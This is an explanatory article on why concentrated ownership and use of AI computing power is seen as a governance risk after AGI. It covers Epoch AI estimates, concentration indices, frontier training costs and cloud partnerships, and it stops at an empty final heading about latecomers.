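# Why the concentration of AI computing power is treated as a governance risk after AGI

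## What compute is and how the argument runs

Compute is the capacity of specialised chips to perform calculations for artificial intelligence. Training a leading AI model takes a great deal of it, and so does running the model for millions of users. A few companies own most of the world's supply, and many writers on AI governance regard that as a danger separate from the risk that an AI system might malfunction or escape control. They argue that if machines come to do most human work, whoever controls the compute those machines run on could gain more power over other people than existing institutions can check.

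### Chips, data centres and units

An AI chip is a processor that carries out huge numbers of simple multiplications and additions at once. These operations make up most of the computation in a modern AI model. The best-known AI chip is the H100, designed by the American company Nvidia. Google has its own line, the TPU, and Amazon has Trainium. A data centre houses thousands of these chips and supplies the electricity, cooling and fast connections they need to work together on one problem.

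The basic unit of compute is the single arithmetic operation, or FLOP (floating-point operation). It suits a job with a beginning and an end, such as training one model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, convert operations into money as follows:

cost = operations ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

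Peak speed is the chip's theoretical maximum, about 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for an H100-class chip. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed a real job achieves, which Denain and Wu assume is 15% to 35% for the main phase of training, and 3,600 converts seconds to hours. At 25% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, a hypothetical run of 10²⁵ operations would need about 11 million chip-hours and cost about $22 million. Ten thousand chips would finish it in about 47 days. Across Denain and Wu's full ranges for utilisation and price ($1.50 to $3 per chip-hour), the cost varies from $12 million to $56 million, so dollar figures for training should be given a wide margin of error.

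Analysts measure a stock of mixed chips in H100-equivalents (H100e) because operations are a clumsy measure for it. In *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), Epoch AI divides a chip's peak speed at 8-bit precision by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them make 2.3 million H100e. The unit reflects only peak speed, so Nvidia's H800, which matches the H100's peak speed, counts as equal to it despite having slower memory and connections.

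Companies often disclose only their electrical power, not their operations or chips. OpenAI reported 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. The 2025 figure is enough to power roughly 1.5 million American homes. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts these figures into about 103,000, 386,000 and 1.7 million H100e. Power grew a little over ninefold in two years while compute grew about seventeenfold, because newer chips do more work per watt. Comparing developers by gigawatts alone therefore overstates the relative compute of those with older chips. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* put the world's stock in January 2026 at more than 15 million H100e, drawing over 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City consumes.

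### What developers use compute for

A frontier developer, a company that trains models at or near the highest capability of the day, uses compute for research experiments, final training runs and inference. The experiments include training small trial models, generating synthetic data and training models that never reach the public. A final training run produces the model that the company releases, and inference is the running of that finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks.

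The final run is a small part of this. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with only about 10% going to the final runs of released models. For two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were about 23% and 12%. These figures cover only three companies and measure spending. Shares of operations could differ, because experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do. Still, "training compute" is misleading if it suggests one big run, and it makes more sense to include experiments unless a source separates them.

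OpenAI's inference compute in 2025 was about as large as its research and training compute combined, according to Epoch AI's reading of reported figures. Inference also matters most for the argument about the period after AGI. If a model can do a skilled employee's job, the amount of inference compute determines how many copies can work at the same time, so doubling the compute roughly doubles the AI workforce.

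### Who owns it, who rents it, who directs it

The supply chain starts with chip makers. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips, Nvidia dominates the design of AI accelerators, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures nearly all of them, according to El Español's *La carrera por la IA está en manos de muy pocos* (2026), a report on OECD findings. The main buyers are the hyperscalers, the largest owners of data centres: Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and, in some counts, Oracle. These five owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. Frontier developers come next, and then customers, who rent chips from a cloud provider or pay for access to a finished model.

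Some firms occupy several of these positions. Google designs chips, owns data centres, rents space in them to outsiders and trains frontier models through Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use.

More than one company can correctly be said to control the compute in the same data centre. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre of about 300,000 H100e in Memphis owned by a direct competitor, Elon Musk's xAI. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes this case and one that is harder to classify: Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own chips for its own cloud customers, and OpenAI receives part of the revenue but has no operational control. A claim about compute concentration therefore needs to specify whether it concerns owning, renting or directing compute. The same analysis finds that the five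 best-supplied frontier developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

### AGI and the time after it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) defines it slightly differently, as AI that competes with humans in every cognitive domain, and reports that many industry insiders expect it before 2030. Post-AGI governance means the institutions and rules that would distribute and check power once such systems exist. Governments as well as companies could hold that power. The same paper examines a scenario in which a government brings AGI development into a single project under its direct control, and it cites a US congressional commission's 2024 call for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project.

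Nobody knows when AGI will arrive, but there is a reason to plan now whether it comes early or late. If AGI weakens the means by which ordinary people restrain the powerful, people who wait until afterwards to write the rules will have less leverage to get them adopted. Insiders' forecasts are another reason to plan now, but a less secure one. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted in August 2026 that he had expected the economy to change much faster after GPT-4 than it did (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*).

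### The argument in six steps

Different writers stress different parts of the case. Put in order, it runs like this:

1. Frontier AI needs very large amounts of compute.
2. Few actors control that compute.
3. Their control decides who can build frontier AI, who can audit it and who can deploy it.
4. Once AI can replace human labour, compute yields the ability to act: its holder can run the equivalent of a large staff without hiring anyone.
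5. Checks on power that rest on human cooperation then weaken.
6. Concentrated compute therefore threatens to concentrate power.

Premises 1 to 3 describe the present, so they can be tested now against evidence. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) gives a blunt version of premise 3. It predicts that a select few will gain nearly exclusive control over AI models as they gain computational power.

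Premises 4 and 5 assume AGI, and the evidence for them is mostly reasoning. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) summarises that reasoning from an earlier analysis. Economies, states and cultures have so far needed human labour, thought and consent to function, which lets people push back by striking, buying elsewhere or voting. A government that depends on clerks and soldiers, for example, has to keep enough of them willing to serve. On this view, if it could run the same offices and weapons on chips, it would no longer need their cooperation, and such checks would weaken even if no one abolished them.

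Each premise could fail independently of the others. Premise 1 would weaken if latecomers could copy frontier results cheaply. Denain and Wu see some sign of this in MiniMax, which spent a larger share of its research budget on final training runs than OpenAI did, but Z.ai does not fit the pattern, and they call the evidence inconclusive. Premise 2 looks strong for ownership of compute but much weaker for its use. Premise 3 would fail if owners rented compute to anyone on equal terms, or if open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download, stayed nearly as capable as the best closed models. Someone could accept these three premises and still reject premise 4 by arguing that acting in the world also takes factories, land, legal permission and time, which a data centre does not supply. Premise 5 fails if the most important checks on power depend on something other than people's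 willingness to work and obey.

The argument requires all five premises to be true, which is less likely than any one of them being true. If each premise has an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, the chance that all five are true is about 33%. But a false premise would rule out only this route to concentrated power. Power could still concentrate through armies or surveillance, even if compute were widely spread.

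The step from the premises to the conclusion also needs support. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) objects that concentration alone establishes neither catastrophe nor permanent disempowerment. To establish either, an account must also explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. That seems right, which is why the conclusion above uses the word "threatens". Most of what remains to be argued concerns premise 5.

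### Who takes it seriously

Concern about concentrated AI power predates the current figures. In its earlier charter, which Euronews (2026) compared with its newer principles, OpenAI expected its mission to require "substantial resources" and promised to keep conflicts of interest from compromising broad benefit. By 2025, political economists and AI safety researchers had written at length about AI and concentrated power. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter by Grey and Segerie (2025), classed concentrated power as a systemic risk, one that can arise even if no AI system misbehaves.

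The heads of the two best-known independent AI developers have both publicly expressed concern about the concentration of power. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told an Indian podcast in February 2026 that he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with it and that it had happened "almost overnight, almost by accident", as Gupta reported for LiveMint. In August, OpenAI's Sam Altman told the podcaster David Senra that he feared a handful of companies or people would end up controlling AI while nobody else had a say in how it changes society, Wheatley reports. In another interview, described in NDTV's *Sam Altman On Why He Has Become A "Bad Guy"*, Altman said AI could go badly wrong if humans lost control of it or if one person, company or country became far too powerful.

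Neither man was talking about compute in particular, and they drew different lessons. Amodei complained that governments had not acted on the risks, and he has argued for more regulation. Altman's concern in August was that people frightened by AI would give up too much liberty for safety, and Wheatley takes this remark as aimed at Amodei. Their warnings about concentrated power are awkward admissions, since each man leads one of the companies in question, but each also has a competitor to criticise. Their statements show that the worry is respectable in the industry, but they are little evidence that it is correct.

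Expert surveys are better evidence, though they also have limits. Saeri and colleagues ran a Delphi study, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and then revise their ratings. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and held three rounds between September and November 2025; 214 people completed all three. The study covered 24 risks over the following five years. Experts rated each risk in the areas they knew by spreading 100 points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for instance, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy.

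"Power centralization" received a mean severity rating of 3.47 out of 5, just below the three risks that tied for first at 3.49. The panel estimated an 18% chance (95% interval: 12% to 25%) that it would cause catastrophic harm if organisations and governments carried on as they were, and an 11% chance if they took pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. When all the experts, whatever their field, chose their three greatest concerns, 23.5% included it, second only to weapons and cyberattacks. In a separate European panel, reported in *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), 55% of panelists named concentration of power as a risk to democratic societies, more than named disinformation.

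The percentages should not be read as forecasts. The larger study surveyed specialists in AI risk, some of whom had nominated themselves, and Saeri and colleagues warn that such people may be more worried than their peers and less well calibrated than trained forecasters. Power centralization was also among the risks on which the experts disagreed more, because it has no historical base rate. The category includes unfair distribution of benefits and growing inequality as well as power, and the estimates run only to 2030, which may well be before any post-AGI period begins.

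In their comments, the study's experts attributed the persistence of this and similar risks partly to economies of scale in compute. But when they assigned responsibility across all the risks, they put most of it on developers and governments and comparatively little on infrastructure providers, a group that includes the chips' owners.

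## How concentrated AI compute is

The argument's second premise is that few actors control compute. This looks stronger for ownership than for use, and the actors who can move chips from one job to another are not exactly the same as those who own or use them. Almost all the public figures come from one research group, which has to infer them because chip companies rarely disclose exact sales. For most chips, the uncertainty intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* extend from the central estimate by a factor of roughly 1.5 in either direction.

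### Owners

Epoch AI estimates that the five largest hyperscalers' share of world compute rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. Google alone owned the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Its own TPUs accounted for nearly 4 million of those. The other four bought most of their compute from Nvidia.

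To estimate who owns Nvidia's chips, Epoch AI starts with Nvidia's statements that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. It then divides that half among companies using financial analysts' estimates, which for 2024 gave Microsoft about 21% of the revenue, Meta 11%, and Amazon and Google 8% each. Epoch also checks the shares against each company's capital spending. It raised Meta's share to about 13% for 2025, because an unchanged 11% would have meant that Meta was spending a shrinking part of its capital budget on Nvidia's products during an AI building boom. This check works less well for Amazon and Google, which also spend heavily on their own chips. Oracle's share before 2025 comes from a single analyst firm's figure.

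The estimates have changed a good deal. Early in the year Epoch AI (2026) cut its count of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million and raised its estimate of Google's TPU compute by 36%. In April, Epoch AI (2026) found that it had counted about 1 million H100e of Oracle's chips twice, which inflated the world total by around 5%. An earlier version of the ownership figures had put the five hyperscalers' share at about two-thirds, up from about 60%. Removing the double count alone raises the two-thirds figure to about 70%. Both versions show the share rising since early 2024, so the rise is more certain than the exact share.

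Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* uses "owner" loosely. It credits rented chips to the cloud company that rents them out, and it credits some data centres to a technology company even though outside investors hold part of them through a joint venture. Such financing is growing. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, has partnered with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone on more than 20 gigawatts of computing infrastructure for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028. That is about ten times what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. If the investors legally own some of it, a strict list of owners will include firms that have no interest in training a model.

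### Users

In September 2026, Epoch AI published estimates of how much compute five developers had available for research, training and inference combined at the end of 2025. Meta Superintelligence Labs is Meta's frontier division, and SpaceXAI is the former xAI, which SpaceX bought. The last two columns are calculated from the medians.

| Developer | Median (H100e) | 90% interval | Share of the five | Share of a 16 million world stock |
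|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28.4% | 10.9% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 25.8% | 9.9% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19.4% | 7.4% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16.3% | 6.2% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10.0% | 3.8% |

These were still the newest user estimates listed on Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* in late November 2026.

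Together the five had about 6.1 million H100e. Their share of the world's working compute depends on how long chips take to install. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, but some were still in transit or in boxes. In its May analysis, Epoch AI assumed a delay of one quarter, which gives a working stock of 16 million and a share of 38% for the five. A delay of two quarters would reduce the stock to 12 million and raise their share to about 51%, though a longer delay would also lower the estimates for Google and Meta. The May finding that the five probably used under half is therefore reasonable, but their share is close to half under some assumptions. The rest probably goes to smaller language-model developers, to running open-weight models, and to other kinds of AI, such as the recommender systems that choose what appears in an Instagram feed.

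The quality of the evidence varies from row to row. For OpenAI, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates the number of chips from disclosed electrical power, assuming that the chips added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion gives 1.64 million H100e, close to the 1.74 million in the main estimate. Anthropic's figure rests largely on a memo to investors in which OpenAI guessed that its rival had 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's own capacity. Anthropic's reported cloud bill for the year, however, was only 42% of OpenAI's. Rapid growth late in the year, cheaper chips or an error in the memo could explain the gap. Part of Anthropic's figure has firmer support from an Amazon campus in Indiana with about 470,000 H100e, which Amazon reportedly built for Anthropic.

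For DeepMind, the difficulty is dividing up Google. Google's finance chief said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute served its cloud business in 2025. Epoch then estimates DeepMind's share of each half, since the cloud business also runs DeepMind's Gemini models for corporate customers:

DeepMind's share = 0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46%

The 35% and 57% involve what Epoch calls "significant guesswork", and the result could be anywhere from about a third to two-thirds. The estimated split between Meta's frontier lab and its recommender systems is even rougher. SpaceXAI's figure is the most certain, because SpaceX is now a listed company and has disclosed a lot about its data centres, though the documentation gives a median of 635,000 and the announcement gives 615,000.

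### One index, several answers

Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of every firm's percentage share. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and ten equal firms score 10 × 10² = 1,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, which is usually easier to picture.

If the five developers are the whole market, their shares give:

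28.4² + 25.8² + 19.4² + 16.3² + 10.0² ≈ 2,200

That is equivalent to about four and a half equal firms. If the market is the whole working stock of 16 million H100e, the same five developers contribute much less:

10.9² + 9.9² + 7.4² + 6.2² + 3.8² ≈ 325

The users of the other 62% of the stock add to this figure. They add almost nothing if they are thousands of small users. If none of them is bigger than OpenAI, they add at most about 650, which brings the total to just under 1,000. The world market is then about as concentrated as one divided among ten or more equal users.

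The 2,200 is relevant to a regulator who wants to know how many well-supplied developers a customer could choose between. It leaves out Chinese developers entirely, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) notes that some developers with fewer chips are competitive in what their models can do. The lower number is relevant to a regulator who wants to know how much compute lies outside the leading developers' hands. But it treats a chip that ranks advertisements as if it were available to a newcomer, when its owner may have no intention of renting it out. (Whether a newcomer could afford enough chips is a separate matter, about the cost of building frontier AI.)

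How alarming a merger looks also depends on the choice of market. If OpenAI and Anthropic combined, the index would rise by twice the product of their shares, or about 1,100 points in the narrow market and 160 in the broad one. Measurement error matters much less than the choice of market. Setting the estimate for DeepMind at the top of its interval and leaving the others at their medians raises the narrow index only from about 2,200 to 2,450.

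Ownership of AI compute is more concentrated than its use when both are measured over the same market. Five hyperscalers own 71% of the world's AI compute, including about 25% for Google and about 10% for Meta. If Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle split the remaining 36 points evenly, the five companies alone contribute about 1,150 to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, and an uneven split would contribute more. Ownership is therefore as concentrated as it would be if fewer than nine owners held equal shares.

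### Who can redirect the chips

Counting chips by owner or by user doesn't show who could put a given chip to a different use. Anthropic's deal for Colossus 1, signed in May 2026, also covers part of Colossus 2, a second site near Memphis, and costs Anthropic $1.25 billion a month, according to Epoch AI. That is $15 billion a year, more than twice Anthropic's reported cloud bill for all of 2025. SpaceX still owns the chips, so its share in a count by owner doesn't change, but a count by user moves all of Colossus 1 from SpaceXAI to Anthropic, its competitor.

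Anthropic decides what to run on those chips for the length of the contract. SpaceX can decline to renew and, depending on the terms, perhaps end the deal early, so notice periods and termination rights matter as much as the number of chips. SpaceX could also break the contract and pay damages later, which would be little help to a customer whose training run had stopped halfway. But it has a good commercial reason not to cut Anthropic off, because doing so would make it harder to keep its other customers. Google, a competitor and the world's largest owner of AI compute, has agreed to rent 110,000 chips from SpaceX for $920 million a month from October 2026, and the startup Reflection AI has signed a deal for $150 million a month.

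Integrated companies face fewer obstacles. Google had about 3.4 million H100e running at the end of 2025, and used about 1.7 million of them for its own purposes rather than for cloud customers. On Epoch's central estimates, DeepMind used 57% of that internal half. If Google's management gave DeepMind the rest, DeepMind's total would rise from about 1.6 million to 2.3 million H100e, well past OpenAI's, and Google wouldn't have to break any customer contracts. Its advertising and search, which fund much of the company, would get worse. Meta could make a similar move with similar drawbacks. OpenAI has no such reserve. The Microsoft chips that run its models are no substitute for one, and since a renegotiation in April 2026 OpenAI no longer receives a share of the revenue from them.

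If developers are compared by how much computing power they can redirect, Google is further ahead than figures based on who uses the chips suggest, and developers that rent are weaker than their chip counts suggest.

### Could two developers absorb the supply?

Use may not stay as spread out as it was in 2025. In its May analysis Epoch AI offered what it called a "naïve illustration". Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together use 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their compute each year, as OpenAI did through 2025, while the world's stock triples. Their share then grows by a third each year:

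share after t years = 20% × (4/3)^t

If the two developers' combined share grows by a third each year, it doubles in about 2.4 years, which Epoch rounds to 2.5. After five years it reaches 84%, which Epoch gives as roughly 80%. If the two split an 80% share evenly, their holdings alone would put the world-stock index at 3,200, roughly ten times what all five developers contribute now.

The formula also gives a share above 100% in the sixth year, so it must fail by then. As the two developers' share grows, their growth rate must converge with the world's, either because they slow down or because chip production speeds up. Epoch thinks speeding up production would be very hard. Spending on AI data centres and chips was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, nearly 1% of gross world product, and sustaining fourfold growth would require spending to more than double every year, even as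 chips get cheaper.

The projection is also sensitive to growth rates that rest on only two years of data. More recent figures are mixed. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of newly sold chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If developers' compute grew as fast as their spending, one growing at Anthropic's rate would double its share of the world's compute in about a year and a half, and one growing at OpenAI's rate would take almost four years. This comparison is crude because a dollar buys more compute each year, which would shorten both times.

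Financing could become a constraint sooner. The hyperscalers build most of the data centres that OpenAI and Anthropic rent, and in June 2026 the hyperscalers' combined capital spending was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Beyond that point, they have to draw on savings or outside investors. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues from Anthropic's building plans that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. That does not rule out its becoming one later. Google and Meta might also decide that their chips are worth more to their own labs than to a tenant. It therefore seems unlikely that two developers will use 80% of the world's compute by 2030, but a substantial rise from 20% seems more likely than not.

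### Concentration by country

All five hyperscalers are American, so companies based in the United States own at least 71% of the world's AI compute. SpaceX's data centres add almost 3 percentage points to that share. Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, or about 1 million H100e, which was considerably less than OpenAI alone was using. Their share had been falling. Treating each country as a single firm gives a concentration index above 5,000, higher than any of the figures for companies.

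The Chinese share is probably somewhat too low. It leaves out foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent compute, and it left out smuggled chips until Epoch AI added an estimate for them at the end of April 2026. Smuggling is hard to measure, but trade records offer some evidence. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, a discrepancy that Epoch AI's *Data Insights* considers consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. The share could also be too low if Chinese owners have become more secretive about their largest machines, but *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) concludes that its coverage has not suffered. These omissions are unlikely to close the gap. Doubling China's share would take about a million extra H100s, and one highly uncertain estimate puts smuggling in 2024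 at a little over 100,000 chips.

These shares are based on where the owners of the compute are headquartered. Epoch's ownership data do not track where the data centres are, and American companies often build them abroad. A government that wants to direct compute can give legal orders to a company based on its territory, but it can physically seize only the data centres inside its borders.

### Chip design and manufacture

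Even fewer companies operate further up the supply chain, where the chips are designed. Nvidia shipped the equivalent of 2.96 million H100 chips in the last quarter of 2025, about 65.5% of the compute from the five main chip designers, according to Voronoi's *Ranked*. Google followed with 976,000, then AMD with 226,000, Amazon with 221,000 and Huawei with 132,000. These shares give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of about 4,800, roughly the concentration of a market split equally between two designers.

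Shipments of Google's TPUs have grown in newer data, but their share of the market may not have. Epoch AI reports that Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100e. If total AI chip shipments had kept growing 2.5 times a year, they would have reached about 9 million H100e by then, and TPUs would have made up about 22% of them, the same share as at the end of 2025.

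Manufacturing is close to the index's maximum because TSMC has a near-monopoly on making the chips and ASML has a monopoly on the machines that print them. AI chips also depend on the fast memory packed alongside the processor, so a memory shortage can hold up processors that TSMC has already made. This memory made up 63% of the component cost of AI chips by May 2026, up from 52% in early 2024.

Chip makers cannot easily control how customers use chips they have already bought. Their leverage comes from future deliveries, and it is unusually large when the world's stock of AI compute is growing rapidly. That stock roughly tripled in 2025, so about two-thirds of it was less than a year old by December. At that pace, a company that received no new chips for a year would lose about two-thirds of its share of the world's compute, even if it kept every chip it had.

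## Who can build frontier AI

Control of compute could keep outsiders from building capable AI at all, or only from building the most capable AI of the day. People often state the argument's third premise loosely enough to cover both claims, but the evidence for them is very different.

### What a frontier model costs

Training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million in 2020, and training GPT-4 cost up to $100 million three years later, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023). *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024), an economic study of the market for large AI models, cites an estimate of $130 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

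Estimates like these usually leave out the experiments that precede the final run. Final runs made up only about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024, so a newcomer that budgeted only for the final run would need about ten times as much if it had to do all its own experiments. Epoch AI cites a projection that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute would nearly double to about $9 billion in 2025. GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI thinks the whole development of GPT-5 probably used more.

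By July 2026, Konwinski's *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* put the total cost of a new frontier model in the billions. He had a reason to stress the expense, because he was arguing for a research commons funded by public and philanthropic money, but the figure is consistent with OpenAI's spending. He also conceded that even a well-funded commons would not match the budgets of the largest private laboratories.

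Compute also helps a developer hire researchers. Korinek and Vipra point out that researchers prefer employers with enough chips for cutting-edge work, and that newcomers often have to pay more to hire people away from the market leaders.

### The natural-monopoly argument

An industry is a natural monopoly if one firm can serve the whole market more cheaply than several could. This tends to happen when a firm has to spend a lot before it serves anyone and little on each customer after that. Korinek and Vipra argue that large AI models have this cost structure. A developer pays once to train a general model, then a much smaller sum to adapt it to each kind of work, and a little for each use. In late 2024, OpenAI charged $1 for roughly 100,000 syllables of GPT-4o's output, which was probably close to what it cost to produce.

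The average cost per customer is then:

average cost = (fixed cost ÷ number of customers) + cost of serving one customer

A developer with fixed costs of $9 billion a year has to recover $9 from each customer if it has a billion of them, and $90 if it has 100 million. The same model can write code, check contracts and plan holidays, so the developer can spread the fixed cost over many industries.

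Rising fixed costs reduce the number of developers that a market of a given size can support. Suppose developers together earn $60 billion a year after the cost of serving customers, and each must spend $15 billion a year to stay at the frontier. The market can then support four developers. If the cost of staying at the frontier triples to $45 billion while the surplus only doubles to $120 billion, it can support two. Korinek and Vipra call this a growing force towards natural monopoly. They also note that better models enlarge the market, and in 2024 they could not tell whether the market or the fixed costs would grow faster.

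So far the market has grown very fast, at least for developers with a leading model. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. A larger market could support more developers, but one company's revenue is a poor guide to whether a newcomer would find customers.

The comparison with earlier technology monopolies is also imperfect. Social networks become more useful as more people join, whereas ChatGPT users gain little when others sign up. Inference took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, so the company's costs rise with use far more than an ordinary software company's do. The barrier to entry comes more from the large upfront cost of developing a model, which a developer has to pay again for each new generation, than from economies of scale in serving customers.

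Competition itself could reduce the number of developers. When rivals sell near-identical products, they undercut one another until the price barely covers the cost of serving a customer, and nobody recovers the cost of training. Korinek and Vipra thought the 2024 market was close to this. They compare it with the early days of digital platforms, when many firms lost money for years before a few survivors earned monopoly profits. In 2024 Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of the startup Inflection AI in exchange for a $650 million licensing deal, and Amazon and Google made similar deals with Adept and Character.ai. Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that a crash could let dominant firms absorb their rivals, as happened in the railway industry.

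### Revenue, reservations and rents

The cost of entry also depends on what incumbents buy. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, describes a loop in which compute produces better models, which attract customers, whose money pays for more compute. Companies that can finance large projects also reserve scarce capacity years in advance.

The loop is visible in 2026 spending figures. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute that year, about three times its 2025 total. Anthropic's spending reportedly rose from about $3 billion in the first quarter to $6 billion in the second, and in April it signed multi-gigawatt expansions with Amazon and Google. These sums include inference, so they are not the price of training one model, but the same contracts supply chips for both training and inference.

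Despite this loop, a later entrant has challenged the first mover. At the end of 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft, which sold products based on OpenAI's models, together took 69% of spending on generative AI, according to the figures Korinek and Vipra use. Anthropic was too small to list separately. Two and a half years later, it was competing with OpenAI for the lead in revenue. It did so with billions of dollars from Amazon and Google, funding that few newcomers can get.

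Incumbents' purchases have made it harder for everyone else to rent AI chips. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. When SemiAnalysis sought as few as 64 H100s or similar chips, half the providers it asked had none left, and customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September. AI laboratories dominated the market for four- and five-year contracts, which they signed in blocks of 50 megawatts or more, and kept older chips off the market by renewing their leases. SemiAnalysis arranges chip rentals and sells price data, so it benefits from a sense of urgency, but Epoch AI also reports that chip-hour prices rose by about 30%.

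Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracks the prices that cloud providers post for on-demand rental. Between October 2024 and November 2026, the median for chips released in 2024 or later rose from $2.12 to $5.45 an hour. For chips from 2020 to 2023, including the H100, it rose only from $1.35 to $1.60, and for older chips it fell. The mix of chips and providers changes from month to month, so some of the increase for the newest group may reflect more expensive chips entering the list. Posted prices are also weak evidence of whether a customer can get the chips.

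Chip availability probably matters more than price in determining who can build frontier AI. The rise in contract prices would increase the cost of a training run of 10²⁵ operations, a size that GPT-4 was the first model to exceed, from about $19 million to $26 million at 25% utilisation. A startup that can raise $19 million can probably raise $26 million. Finding the 10,000 chips needed to finish the run in seven weeks would be much harder, because even 64 are hard to find.

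### Cloud partnerships

OpenAI and Anthropic reached the frontier by renting chips and partnering with companies that owned data centres, so a developer can build frontier AI without owning any itself.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, studied three of these partnerships using its power to demand documents. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) lists publicly reported investments of $13.75 billion by Microsoft in OpenAI, $8 billion by Amazon in Anthropic and $2.55 billion by Google in Anthropic. In return, the cloud companies received equity and some rights to a share of revenue. They also gained, to varying degrees, rights to be consulted, some control, and exclusive or preferential treatment.

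The agreements required the developers to spend a large part of the investment on their partner's cloud services, which FTC staff call "circular spending". This helps explain how a startup could get so much compute so early. The cloud company gets much of its cash back as revenue and keeps its stake in the developer, so the investment is less risky than it looks. The developer gets access to chips, in some cases at a discount.

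The staff identified three possible harms to competition:

- A cloud company might limit the compute available to developers in which it has no stake.
- Contractual commitments and technical barriers could make it expensive for a developer to change cloud providers or use several.
- The cloud companies, all of which build AI models of their own, could learn confidential details of their partners' models, finances and customers.

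The first of these bears most directly on who can build. The staff treated it as a risk to watch and did not find that any cloud company had turned a developer away. They also did not judge whether anyone had broken the law, and their evidence from the companies ended in September 2024. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, went a little further in the FTC's announcement, saying that such partnerships can create lock-in and deprive startups of key inputs. Commissioner Andrew Ferguson, joined by Commissioner Melissa Holyoak, dissented in part from the report in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025).

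In March 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI did not qualify for investigation under its merger rules, because Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but had not gained control of it.

Some AI developers have become less dependent on a single cloud provider. In 2024 Korinek and Vipra worried that Microsoft, as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and a developer of competing models, could "strangle" OpenAI. OpenAI has since signed with Google and, in February 2026, with Amazon. Anthropic has added the cloud company CoreWeave to its suppliers. Developers with tens of billions of dollars to spend can evidently find other providers, but that doesn't mean small developers can, because they need the chips more than any cloud company needs their business.

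### Why latecomers can still catch up

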